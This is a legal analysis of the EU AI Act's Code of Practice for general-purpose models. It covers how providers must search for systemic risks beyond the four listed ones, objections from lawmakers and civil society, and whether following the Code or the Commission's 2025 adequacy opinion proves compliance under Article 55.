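Most of the analysis in step (b) points towards a systemic risk. The images violate people's privacy, which is a fundamental right, and the harm can spread through every app that uses the model. A few users can target thousands of people within hours, and victims may never get all the copies removed. The sources of risk in Appendix 1.3 also apply, particularly the model's ability to process images, its number of end users, and how easily someone can remove its guardrails.

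The remaining requirement is that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Simpler image generators can already produce such pictures. This would not matter under the broad reading of Article 3(65), but under the comparative version of the narrow reading, the company has to work out how much its own model adds.

The answer depends heavily on what the company measures. Suppose, with invented figures, that a skilled user of an older tool gets a convincing picture in 90 of 100 attempts, and that the new model succeeds in 92. If the company compares only these rates, its model seems to add almost nothing. But perhaps the older tool requires some technical knowledge and an afternoon to set up, while anyone can use the new model with one photograph and one sentence. The number of people able to cause the harm could then rise a hundredfold, and a company that reported only the success rates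 would miss most of the added risk.

The company could lawfully drop the risk at step (c). If it made a fair comparison and found that its model added little, perhaps because widely used tools already produced better images just as easily, it could conclude in good faith that the risk was not specific to high-impact capabilities. That conclusion holds only if the narrow reading is correct. If the Court of Justice adopted the broad reading, the company would have been wrong to drop the risk, despite its careful work.

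Other reasons for dropping it would be wrong on either reading:

- The company might point out that older tools can also make such images and stop there. That amounts to the strict version of the specificity test, which would exclude most of the Act's own examples as well.
- It might rely on a filter that blocks most requests. Safeguards matter when the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, but they do not show that the risk is absent. Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities.
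- It might argue that the developers of apps should deal with the problem. Under recital (b) of the Code, the assessment should take account of the software into which others may foreseeably integrate the model.

If the risk stays on the list, the company has to develop scenarios, test the model and set a criterion for acceptability. Capability tiers would be an awkward criterion because the model can already make the images. A limit on how often determined users get past the safeguards might be more suitable. Under Measure 4.2, the company may release the model only if it finds the risk acceptable.

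A decision to drop the risk is also not permanent. The company must repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for releasing the model. The Code's examples of such grounds include serious incidents and near misses. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the Model Report at least every six months. If users began to make intimate images with the model in large numbers, the company would have to consider that evidence in a new search for risks and could no longer rely on a comparison from before the release.

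### The complaint that fundamental rights had become optional

Eight politicians who negotiated the AI Act objected to a draft of the Code in March 2025, about three and a half months before the Commission published the final text. They signed *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. Five were sitting members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of its lead negotiators on the Act. Two were former members, and the eighth was Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states' governments during Spain's presidency of the Council. Fortune (2025) published the letter in full and reported that Benifei thought the political climate might have contributed to the weakening of the draft.

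They complained that the draft made assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy "suddenly entirely voluntary". They insisted that the negotiators had never intended this and asked Virkkunen to reject any code that did not protect against those risks. They worried about models that promote extreme political positions, help foreign powers interfere in elections, discriminate, or spread illegal content.

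The letter's main legal argument is that the Act separates the question of which models it covers from the question of which risks their providers must assess. The signatories said the draft confused the two by also using the capability test for models to narrow the list of risks. Once a model is covered, they argued, its provider must assess any systemic risk the model poses, including risks to fundamental rights, with no further narrowing by severity or significance.

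This argument has some support in Article 51, which allows the Commission to classify a model because of its impact. But the letter quotes only the part of Article 3(65) about public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. It leaves out the important requirement that a risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. That requirement is part of the definition of systemic risk, so the capability test cannot be only a test of which models the law covers. The letter is good evidence of what several negotiators thought they had agreed, but they wrote it after the Act had become law, and a court would give more weight to the text. The chairs who drafted the Code read that text in nearly the opposite way, treating specificity as the core of the definition in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces.

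*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), signed by groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19, the 5Rights Foundation and the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, made a more practical case. The signatories objected that the draft had moved fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images into an appendix of risks for "potential consideration". They argued that this replaced investigation with a choice left to the provider. In their view, it would also limit independent evaluators to the risks the provider had selected, and let providers withhold information about other risks from companies that build on their models.

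They also answered the claim that such harms come from the chatbot or app, not the underlying model. They argued that risks to fundamental rights depend on how a company trains and fine-tunes its model, so the provider can address them at the source. This argument is convincing for bias that a model learns in training, which reaches many products at once. It is less convincing for harms that arise mostly from one app's design, although the provider can often foresee those too.

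The final Code partly addresses the complaint. Signatories can no longer treat risks to fundamental rights as optional, because these are now one of the five types of risk that every signatory must consider and reach a conclusion about. Signatories "will draw upon" examples that include discrimination, democratic processes, child sexual abuse material and intimate images. They also give the AI Office a description of how they searched for risks.

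But the final text does not guarantee that a provider will assess any of these risks in full. The fixed list covers them only where they overlap with harmful manipulation, and specificity to high-impact capabilities remains an essential characteristic of a systemic risk. The groups' point about independent evaluators also still largely holds. The Code ties outside evaluation to the risks the signatory has identified, so an evaluator may have no right of access to test for a risk the signatory dropped.

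### What the companies' public documents cover

If signatories run the open search seriously, at least some of them might be expected to find systemic risks beyond the four. Their public frameworks, which set out each company's general policy for assessing and controlling risks, show little sign of this. Model Reports, by contrast, each apply to a particular model or group of models.

The clearest recent example is Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company announced in December 2025. Anthropic published it to comply with SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI, and also uses it for other regulatory requirements. On a transparency page updated on 23 July 2026, Anthropic lists the framework's risks as cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation, which correspond closely to the Code's four. On the same page, Anthropic says it also studies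 discrimination, child safety and election integrity, but it presents these as "other domains", separate from the framework and its system of tiers.

There are at least two possible explanations for this separation. Anthropic may have run the open search and concluded that none of these other risks is specific to high-impact capabilities, which would be consistent with the Code if the reasoning was sound. Or it may treat the four named risks as the whole of its systemic-risk work and handle everything else under ordinary product policy, which would not be consistent with the Code.

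Microsoft's public Frontier Governance Framework covers even less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that it tracks CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and "advanced autonomy", which includes the ability to do AI research. The evaluation gave Microsoft 25% for its coverage of the risks in the research literature, and recommended that Microsoft either monitor persuasion and loss of control or better justify excluding them. However, the framework predates the Code, since the civil society letter of March 2025 already cites it, so it is weak evidence of how Microsoft now applies Measure 2.1.

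The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares Measure 2.1 with frameworks from several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI but not Mistral. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework predates the final Code, while the Google and xAI documents came out one to three months after it. The table lists the main risk categories in each company's document.

| Company | Public document | Main risk categories | Categories beyond the four |
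|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | CBRN, cyber offence, sabotage and loss of control, harmful manipulation | None; separate work on discrimination, child safety and election integrity |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, 22 September 2025 | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | None |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, by March 2025 | CBRN, offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy | None |
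| Mistral | Not in the Institute's comparison | Not established | Not established |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | None |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, 20 August 2025 | Malicious use, loss of control | None |

Appendix 1.4 includes automated AI research and self-improvement under loss of control, so neither is an additional category. None of the five frameworks has a separate category for discrimination, privacy, intimate images or concentration of power. Companies revise these policies often, and Anthropic updated its older Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, so the 2025 entries may not match the other companies' current policies.

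The pattern also began before the Code. In their March 2025 letter, civil society groups complained that all but one of the industry frameworks cited in support of the draft failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Google's omitted bias and discrimination. The companies had mostly designed these policies for catastrophic risks. Perhaps they kept their existing categories, and the Code's fixed list gave them little reason to change. In that case, the Code may have helped preserve the narrow focus but did not cause it.

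Some outside testing follows the same categories. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) gathers test results for nine companies' models and sorts them under the four specified risks. Its overall grades range from B+ for Anthropic to F+ for Mistral. One test, filed under harmful manipulation, uses requests for harmful social and political content from 34 countries. Tests filed under one of the four risks can therefore provide evidence about other harms, but a test of whether a model refuses to write propaganda would show little about whether it discriminates.

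Outsiders cannot tell from the public documents whether a signatory has complied with Measure 2.1, because those documents may omit material that the AI Office receives. Under Measure 10.2, companies publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The AI Office gets the framework unredacted and the Model Report with only the redactions that national security laws require. A company whose public framework covers only the four named risks may have given the AI Office a careful explanation of why it rejected discrimination or intimate images as systemic risks, or no explanation at all.

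## What does following the Code prove?

Following the Code gives a signatory good but not conclusive evidence that it complies with Article 55. It does not create the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would. The evidence also covers only what the signatory did, so a company that assessed the four specified systemic risks but skipped the open search has little evidence of compliance for any other risk.

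### What Article 55(2) provides

Article 55(2), reproduced on activeMind.legal's *Article 55* page, has one sentence for each way of showing compliance: following a code, following a harmonised standard, or using some other means. Article 53(4), on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, is nearly identical but covers the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, so a court ruling on either paragraph would probably settle the meaning of both.

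Under the first sentence of Article 55(2), providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate that they meet the four duties in Article 55(1). "May" makes this optional, and "demonstrate" makes a code a means of proving compliance with Article 55(1) itself. Lawmakers did not write that a provider following a code "shall be deemed to comply".

Still, "rely on" must have some effect, because the sentence would give providers nothing if the Commission could disregard their adherence to a code. On a reasonable reading, the Commission has to treat adherence as relevant evidence and needs a reason, such as a gap in the assessment, to find adherence insufficient. No court has decided how much weight adherence deserves.

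The first sentence also lets providers rely on a code only "until a harmonised standard is published". If the first standard covered only cybersecurity, the duty in point (d), a literal reading would stop providers from relying on the Code for anything, including the assessment of systemic risks under point (b), for which there would still be no standard. Keeping the Code available for whatever the standard left out would make more sense, but the text does not provide for that.

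Under the second sentence, compliance with a harmonised standard "grants providers the presumption of conformity", which is much stronger wording than "may rely on". Courts usually assume that lawmakers who use different words in neighbouring sentences mean different things, so it is hard to read a presumption into the weaker phrase. Recital 41 of the 2026 amendments supports this reading because it rules out a presumption for codes.

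Even a standard gives the presumption of conformity only "to the extent that" it covers the obligations, so a provider could have the presumption for some duties but not others. activeMind.legal's *Article 40* page shows the same limit in the Act's general rule on standards, which applies to both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Under that rule, a model can conform to a whole standard or to "parts thereof", and the presumption begins only once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal.

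The third sentence requires providers that do not adhere to an approved code "or" do not comply with a harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. (Whether the Commission has "approved" the Code in this sense depends on what its adequacy finding did.) Read literally, the "or" would require even the most diligent signatory to show alternative means for now, because no harmonised standard exists. That would make the first sentence pointless, so the third must be meant for providers that neither adhere to an approved code nor comply with a standard. The European Commission applies it that way in paragraph 95 of the Guidelines, where it expects alternative means only from providers outside the Code.

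### How a presumption works in EU product law

The presumption of conformity comes from the law on ordinary products. The European Ombudsman traces it to the "New Approach" of 1985, under which EU laws set only "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to harmonised standards. For example, a law might require that a toy not choke a small child, and a standard might then set the minimum size of its parts.

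In its FAQ on AI standards, the European Commission describes how a standard gets this effect:

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standardisation bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and specifies which legal requirements the standard should cover.
2. The bodies draft and publish the standard. Commission officials attend some of the meetings but do not write the text.
3. The Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission submits the standard's reference for publication in the Official Journal.
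4. A company that meets the standard is then presumed to meet the requirements, and an authority that disagrees has to disprove it.

Companies benefit most from the last step, because a manufacturer that proves its product is safe in some other way must itself persuade the authority.

The Court of Justice of the European Union explained the legal status of harmonised standards in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016). James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin, on a layer of crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked until the building was unusable, and the builder spent €1.5 million on repairs. The Irish High Court blamed pyrite in the rock and found that the rock did not meet the Irish version of a harmonised standard, particularly on sulphur content. It held Irish Asphalt liable for breach of contract. On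 appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU court about the standard's legal status and about the presumption.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the standard "forms part of EU law", even though a private body had drafted it and manufacturers did not have to follow it. The standard determined whether a product benefited from the presumption. The Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the drafting, and the standard had legal effects only because the Commission had published a reference to it. One of those effects was that member states could not impose additional conditions for selling and using a conforming product. Manufacturers could still prove conformity by other means, but in the Court's view this did not diminish the standard's legal effects.

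The judgment also limits the presumption. The presumption was meant to let building products circulate freely in the EU, so the Irish courts did not have to apply it in a dispute between a builder and its supplier. Only the clauses identified in an annex to the standard gave rise to the presumption, so conformity with another clause would not have been enough. The Irish court also asked how someone can rebut the presumption, but the Court did not need to answer because it had held that the presumption did not apply to the contract. The judgment therefore does not show how much evidence an authority would need to rebut a presumption.

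Outsiders drafted both the Code and the standard in that case, under the Commission's supervision and in support of an EU law. But the Court's conclusion depended heavily on the presumption and on publication of the reference, and the Code has no equivalent of either. So a signatory could not use the judgment to argue that the Code is part of EU law in the same sense.

The Court repeated that it can interpret non-binding EU measures, as well as measures that outside bodies adopt to implement an EU act. If a dispute depended on the meaning of Measure 2.1, the Court could therefore probably interpret it without treating the Code as binding.

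The missing presumption would matter if, for example, the Commission suspected that a company's tests for cyber offence were too weak. If the company had used the tests in a harmonised standard, the Commission would have to show that the company had failed in its duty despite following the standard, and much of the criticism would be of the standard itself. If the company had used tests that satisfied the Code, the Commission could directly assess whether they were adequate under Article 55, with adherence to the Code as one piece of evidence among others.

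This difference is easy to exaggerate, because the Commission must find an infringement before it can fine anyone. A signatory without a presumption of conformity is therefore not presumed to be in breach. But the Commission can build its case on gaps in the signatory's evidence without first having to overturn a legal conclusion in the signatory's favour.

### What signatories gain

The Guidelines are the fullest account of how the Commission intends to treat signatories. In paragraph 94, the Commission calls adherence to a code it has found adequate "a straightforward way of demonstrating compliance". It commits to focusing its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the code, and expects to trust them more because they are open about their measures.

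According to paragraph 95, providers that do not adhere to the Code may receive more requests for information and for access so that the AI Office can evaluate their models. The stated reason is that the AI Office will know less about how these providers comply, including how they change their models over time.

The European Commission addresses the presumption of conformity most clearly in paragraph 100, where it describes a code as "a temporary tool" and states that compliance with harmonised standards gives that presumption, "as opposed to adherence to a code of practice". The Commission may count adherence in a provider's favour when it sets a fine, which presupposes that a provider can follow the Code and still break the law.

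The Commission's undertaking to "focus" on adherence to the Code matters a great deal in practice, because a regulator with limited staff will miss things it does not look for. But it is weak legal protection, because the Commission has said only where it will look first, and has not promised to look nowhere else. It also does not protect a company that assessed only the four specified risks, because such a company has not adhered to the Code.

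The Code itself is worded just as cautiously. Under Objective A, the first of its stated aims, it serves as a guide for demonstrating compliance with Articles 53 and 55, but signatories recognise that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory can hardly argue later that signing the Code is enough to prove compliance.

Objective A does not by itself show that there is no presumption, however. A presumption that an authority can rebut is not conclusive either, so Objective A's wording would also fit a code that created one. The stronger evidence against a presumption is the contrast between the first two sentences of Article 55(2), together with paragraph 100 of the Guidelines and Recital 41 of the 2026 amendments.

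Signing the Code therefore does not give a provider a presumption of conformity. In questions and answers last updated on 20 July 2026, the European Commission calls adherence "a simple and transparent way to demonstrate compliance". This is accurate but easy to misread, because it describes how easily a company can present its case and leaves open whether the case succeeds. In its FAQ on standards, the Commission is more explicit and calls the presumption "unique to harmonised standards". That slightly overstates the point, because common specifications also give a presumption under Article 41 of the Act, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024). These are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself if the standardisation bodies do not deliver.

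*EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a July 2025 briefing by the law firm William Fry, goes further than the Commission. According to the briefing, the Commission had confirmed that "signing up will be treated as strong proof of compliance". A reader could easily mistake this for a claim that signing creates a presumption, which the briefing does not make. The briefing also fails to distinguish signing the Code from following it. Signing commits a company to the Code but does not show whether it has since tested its model or searched for risks.

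The same briefing describes signatories as "shielded from regulatory scrutiny for a year" and companies that do not sign as facing "immediate legal risk". The first description had some basis, because the European Commission announced that, in the year from 2 August 2025, it would not reproach signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment. But the Commission could not yet enforce the duties against anyone during that year, so the risk to companies outside the Code was not immediate either. The grace period has since ended.

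### Three providers and one unlisted risk

Suppose three companies each supply a model that runs a popular chatbot, and new research links heavy use of such chatbots to worsening depression. Public mental health is one of the Code's examples for the open search, but it is not one of the four specified risks. Suppose also that nobody has decided whether this risk meets the definition in Article 3(65).

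Alder, Birch and Cedar are invented companies. Alder signed the Code, ran the open search, considered the risk and gave written reasons for excluding it. Birch signed the Code and assessed only the four specified risks. Cedar did not sign the Code.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can prove now | It ran the required search and had reasons for excluding the risk | It assessed the four specified risks | Whatever its own tests and records show |
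| What the Code adds on this risk | Evidence of a sound procedure | Nothing | A yardstick for comparison |
| What it still has to show | The risk really does fall outside Article 3(65) | The risk is not systemic, or other work met the duty | Its own method is adequate and its conclusion is right |

**Alder** is in the best position. Its records might show that it compared its model with older ones and found that heavy users of the older ones did just as badly. Alder could then argue that the risk was not specific to high-impact capabilities. If the Commission concentrates on adherence to the Code, as it has undertaken to do, it will find that Alder did what Measure 2.1 requires. To take the matter further, the Commission would need to find a flaw in Alder's reasoning or new evidence.

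But Alder has proved only that its procedure was sound. As in the example of intimate images, a court that adopted the broad reading of "specific" could still find that Alder should have assessed and mitigated the risk. In that case, Alder might not have followed the Code either, since the Code uses the Act's definition. Alder's records would still help show that it had acted carefully and in good faith.

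A harmonised standard would help Alder here. If a standard contained the same search procedure and Alder had followed it, the Commission would have to show that excluding the risk was wrong. Under the Code, the Commission can ask Alder to justify the exclusion and reject an unconvincing answer.

Signing the Code does not help **Birch** with this risk. Article 55(2) lets a provider rely on a code, but Birch did not carry out the part of the Code that deals with unlisted risks. Its work on biological weapons or cyber offence, however good, contains no information about depression.

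Birch may still have complied with the Act. If its product team had already studied distressed users and built safeguards for them, Birch could offer that work as an alternative means of compliance. For this risk, it would then be in much the same position as a company that had never signed the Code. Birch could instead try to show now that the risk is not systemic. If it succeeded, it would have broken a commitment under the Code but would not have failed to assess a risk that Article 55 covers. It would still have to explain how it met a duty to assess "possible" systemic risks without looking for any beyond the four.

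**Cedar** has to justify its whole approach to Article 55, which takes much more work than citing a published code, but it can choose its method. Suppose it spent a year working with psychiatrists, found a small effect among heavy users, and changed the model to reduce it. Cedar would then have much better evidence than Birch on this one risk, because its evidence concerns the risk itself. Cedar should still expect more requests for information than either signatory.

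Cedar might follow every measure in the Code without signing it. Article 55(2) refers to providers that "rely on" or "adhere to" a code and does not mention signatures. But the European Commission's Guidelines introduce adherence as "signing and implementing" a code, so the Commission would probably treat Cedar as a provider that does not adhere. Cedar could still submit the same tests and reasoning as Alder and call them alternative adequate means. It would be odd for the Commission to accept that evidence from Alder and reject it from Cedar, though only Alder would benefit from the promised focus on adherence.

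### The state of standardisation

There appears to be no harmonised standard for Article 55, and as of mid-2026 the Commission does not seem to have requested one. Its FAQ on standards, as of 31 May 2026, lists ten areas in which it has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. All ten concern AI systems or their providers, and none is for general-purpose models. According to the FAQ, the standards in development "focus specifically on high-risk AI systems". The Commission's request to the two bodies also describes the standards' purpose in terms of high-risk systems.

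The lack of standards seems deliberate. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, an undated report from a regulatory news service, says the Commission is delaying the launch of standards for general-purpose models so that it can test the Code first. If so, the Code will remain the main way to demonstrate compliance for some time, and no provider will have a presumption of conformity.

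The Commission may have requested a standard since May 2026, but one is very unlikely to be finished by October, given how slowly the work on high-risk systems has gone. CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee in June 2021 and expected to publish the first harmonised standards only in 2026, after which the Commission still had to review them. EU lawmakers cited the late standards as one reason for amending the Act in July 2026.

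Common specifications are not a quick way round this. According to the European Commission's Guidelines, the Commission may adopt them if it has requested standards and the standardisation bodies have not produced satisfactory ones in time. It cannot meet that condition without first making a request.

A future standard could name the same four risks as the Code. If it contained only tests and safeguards for those four, a provider that met it would have a presumption of conformity only for its work on them. The presumption would not extend to depression among chatbot users, discrimination or any other unlisted risk, because the standard would not cover the duty to assess them. If the standard also prescribed an open search for risks, as Measure 2.1 does, a provider that carried out the search properly could claim a presumption for that part of the duty too.

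A third kind of standard, one whose annex overstates what it covers, would cause more trouble. According to the Commission's FAQ, each harmonised standard will have an annex matching its clauses to the requirements in the Act. Suppose a standard dealt only with the four risks, but its annex listed it as covering the whole of Article 55(1)(b). A provider would then argue that meeting the standard gave it a presumption for every systemic risk. The Commission could reply that the presumption depends on what the standard covers, and that a standard that never mentions a risk, and has no procedure for finding it, does not cover the duty to assess it. The words "to the extent that" favour the Commission's reply. In *James Elliott*, though, the annex identified the clauses that gave the presumption, and the Court did not have to consider an annex that overstated the standard's coverage. The Commission's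 best protection would be to refuse to publish the standard's reference until the annex was corrected.

A narrow standard could also make unlisted risks harder to deal with, because Article 55(2) limits how long providers can rely on the Code. If publication of any standard ended that reliance, a company like Alder would lose its published basis for the open search and get no presumption in its place. It could present the same search as an alternative adequate means, but it would have to explain why the method was adequate, as Cedar does now.

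## What did the Commission decide when it found the Code adequate?

On 1 August 2025, the Commission issued an opinion that the Code adequately covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and the AI Board published an assessment with the same conclusion. Both judged the text of the Code, which includes the open search for further risks, so the finding does not help a signatory that assessed only the four specified systemic risks. The finding also has less legal force than some law firms have suggested. The Commission had a stronger power, to approve a code by implementing act, but it appears never to have used it, and EU lawmakers abolished that power in July 2026.

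### What the Commission and the Board examined

Article 56(6) gave the AI Office and the Board a fairly narrow task in 2025. According to the text quoted by Taylor Wessing (2025), they had to assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and publish the result. They did not have to check how any company was applying the Code, and there was little to check because the obligations only began to apply on 2 August.

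The Commission and the Board both concluded that the Code is "an adequate voluntary tool" for demonstrating compliance, according to the Commission's page about the Board. The Commission's assessment is Opinion C(2025) 5361, and the Board's is a separate document listed on that page. Because the Board represents the member states, the finding also had support from national governments.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the Commission's Opinion matched the twelve commitments in the Code's three chapters to duties in the Act. The Commission linked the documentation commitments to the Act's annex on technical documentation, incident reporting to Article 55(1)(c), and cybersecurity to Article 55(1)(d). It highlighted adversarial testing and simulations, and noted that evaluations must be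 reproducible and must inform the decision on whether a risk is acceptable.

The most important duty for unlisted risks is in Article 55(1)(b). Digital Policy Alert reports no separate finding on how signatories identify those risks, but the Opinion's conclusion concerns Article 55 as a whole. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the Code "adequately covers the obligations provided for in Articles 53 and 55", which include Article 55(1)(b).

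The reported reservations are mild. Digital Policy Alert notes that the Code remains subject to monitoring, evaluation and possible adaptation. BABL AI's *EU Commission Confirms General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as Adequate Tool* (2025) reports that the Commission encouraged exploring performance metrics and expanding reporting in later versions. The adequacy finding does not depend on anyone adopting these suggestions.

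### Does covering Article 55 mean that following the Code satisfies it?

A signatory could argue from the Opinion that a company that follows the Code satisfies Article 55. The Commission, which enforces Article 55, has found that the Code covers the article's duties. On this argument, the Code would not cover those duties if a company could carry out every measure in it and still fall short of Article 55.

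The Commission's public language encourages this inference. The Commission tells providers that those who sign "can show they comply with the AI Act by adhering to the code", and that this will give them more legal certainty than other methods. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* goes further and reports that the Code "meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55". That wording is loose, because those articles impose requirements on companies, and a code can only describe how companies can meet them.

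The 2026 amendments give a better reason for caution, because consecutive changes set different tests for two kinds of code. For codes on labelling AI-generated content, the new Article 50(7) has the Commission assess "whether adherence to those codes of practice is adequate to ensure compliance". For codes on general-purpose models, the new Article 56(6) has it assess only whether they "cover the obligations". This second test concerns what the code contains, rather than what happens when a company follows it.

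This contrast may be partly accidental. Article 50(7) uses the procedure in Article 56(6), and the recital that explains both changes treats the two kinds of code alike. Still, a provider that reads "cover" as "ensure compliance" would have to explain why lawmakers used the stronger phrase for labelling and not for systemic risk.

The finding also supports an opposing inference, that the Code is adequate because it contains an open search. Article 55(1)(b) applies to every risk that meets the definition in Article 3(65). Without point (1) of Measure 2.1, which requires the search, the Code would not require signatories to do anything about risks outside the four, including any that nobody had noticed when the experts wrote it. The Commission could hardly have found the Code adequate if it covered only part of the duty, so a company that skips the search cannot use the finding as an excuse.

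Suppose a law requires landlords to check their buildings for fire hazards. An official guide lists four hazards that every landlord must check and also requires a walk-through to look for others. The fire authority declares that the guide covers the legal duty. A landlord who checks only those four and misses a blocked exit cannot blame the guide, because it also required the walk-through.

A provider cannot know whether the four specified risks are the only ones that meet the definition in Article 3(65) without looking for others. Under the narrow reading of "specific", they might in principle be the only ones. A code that named only those four would then have covered the whole duty, and the open search would be only a precaution. But this would require every other risk to fail the definition, both now and as models improve.

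The second inference is therefore stronger, although it depends on how the Act and the Code relate to each other. Digital Policy Alert's summary does not attribute that reasoning to the Commission.

The two inferences conflict less in practice than they seem to, because doing what the Code says includes running the search. Birch, the invented company that assessed only the four risks, is not safe under either inference. Even though Alder ran the search, it is safe under the first inference only if it was right to exclude chatbot-related depression, because the Code uses the Act's definition of systemic risk.

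The first inference is more useful for deciding how thoroughly a provider must assess a risk it has identified. Suppose a signatory updates its Model Report every six months, as the Code normally requires for the most capable models, and the Commission later claims that Article 55 required monthly updates. Unless something had changed, such as a serious incident, the signatory could fairly reply that the Commission had already accepted the Code's timetable as adequate. That reply would not work for a risk the signatory never looked for, because the Commission has not accepted leaving such risks out.

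### What force does the Opinion have, and could anyone challenge it?

Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, recommendations and opinions have "no binding force", unlike regulations, directives and decisions. The Opinion therefore cannot release a provider from a duty in Article 55 of the AI Act or bind a court interpreting that article. The Commission can also change its mind, since Article 56(6) requires it to keep evaluating whether codes achieve their objectives.

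Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* calls the findings "so-called adequacy decisions". In data protection law, an adequacy decision is a binding decision by the Commission that a country outside the EU protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there without special safeguards. The finding on the Code has no comparable effect.

Article 263 of the same treaty would be an obstacle to anyone asking a court to annul the Opinion, because it allows actions against acts of the EU institutions "other than recommendations and opinions". However, the courts consider an act's substance as well as its title. In *Belgium v Commission* (2018), the Court of Justice rejected Belgium's action to annul a Commission recommendation on online gambling because the recommendation was not meant to have binding effects. The Court accepted that the outcome could be different for an act that was a recommendation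 only in name.

A challenger could argue that the Opinion is one of these exceptions. Under Recital 41 of the EU's 2026 amending regulation, providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". So the assessment seems to determine whether a provider may use the Code under Article 55(2), which looks like a legal effect. The Commission would probably reply that this effect comes from the Act and is modest. Relying on a code gives no presumption of conformity, and providers can still prove compliance in other ways. The Commission's position seems stronger, but no court has ruled on it.

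It is probably too late to challenge the 2025 finding directly. The treaty allows two months for such actions, plus a few days, so the period ended in autumn 2025. Companies and campaign groups would also have had to show that the Opinion directly affected their own legal position, which would have been hard for a civil society group complaining that the Code requires too little of others. A new assessment of a revised code would start a new period.

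The Opinion could still reach a court indirectly. In *Belgium v Commission*, the Court of Justice confirmed that national courts can ask it to rule on the validity and interpretation of any act of the EU institutions, including non-binding ones. For example, if a business customer sued a provider for breaking a contractual promise to comply with the AI Act, the provider might cite the Opinion in its defence, and the national court could then ask the Court of Justice to rule on it. A provider that had been following the Code could also cite the Opinion when challenging a fine.

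Because the Opinion is not binding, the Commission or a court can leave it in place and still conclude that a provider missed a systemic risk and did less than Article 55 requires.

### Adequacy and approval were separate steps

Until July 2026, the Commission could go beyond assessing a code's adequacy and approve it by implementing act, which gave the code "general validity" within the Union.

Law firms have sometimes treated the two steps as one. Baker McKenzie (2025) wrote that the Commission confirmed the Code's "formal approval" on 1 August, and Latham & Watkins wrote that the Code "has general validity" through the Commission's endorsement. Under the original Article 56(6), only an implementing act could give the Code general validity, but the Commission issued an opinion instead. The Commission's page on the Code calls the finding an "endorsement", a vague word that may have added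 to the confusion.

The Commission does not seem to have adopted an approving act later either. Its page on the Code mentions only the adequacy finding. Recital 41 of the 2026 regulation says it is "not strictly necessary" to approve these codes by an implementing act. Lawmakers would be unlikely to write that without further comment if the Commission had already approved the only code on general-purpose models.

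The official text of the amending regulation is the authoritative source for how Article 56(6) changed. Copies of the AI Act that still contain the approval power are out of date.

| | Before 27 July 2026 | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses a code | The AI Office and the Board | The Commission |
| The Board's part | Joint assessor | Gives an opinion, of which the Commission must take "utmost account" |
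| What they assess | Whether the code covers Articles 53 and 55 | The same |
| Who publishes the assessment | The AI Office and the Board | The Commission |
| Approval and general validity | Possible by implementing act | Removed |
| Common rules under Article 56(9) | Possible if a code is late or inadequate | The same |

The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, so it would need good reasons to depart from it, but the Board has no veto. Suppose most member states thought a revised code neglected discrimination. Before the amendment, their representatives on the Board could have refused to find the code adequate, and it was unclear from the Act what would follow if the Board and the AI Office disagreed. Now the Commission could find the code adequate despite the Board's objection.

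The amendment does not appear to affect the 2025 finding. The test is unchanged, and neither the new Article 56(6) nor Recital 41 requires reassessing a code already found adequate.

### The word "approved" in Article 55(2)

The first sentence of Article 55(2) does not mention approval, but the third, in activeMind.legal's copy, requires providers that do not adhere to an "approved code of practice" to demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance. If "approved" means approved by implementing act, no company in the EU adheres to an approved code, and the third sentence applies even to signatories that follow the Code carefully.

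This literal reading has some support. The original Act used "assess" and "approve" for different steps in the same paragraph, and lawyers usually assume that a law uses its words consistently. When lawmakers wrote "approved" in Article 55(2), they had a specific procedure that the word could refer to.

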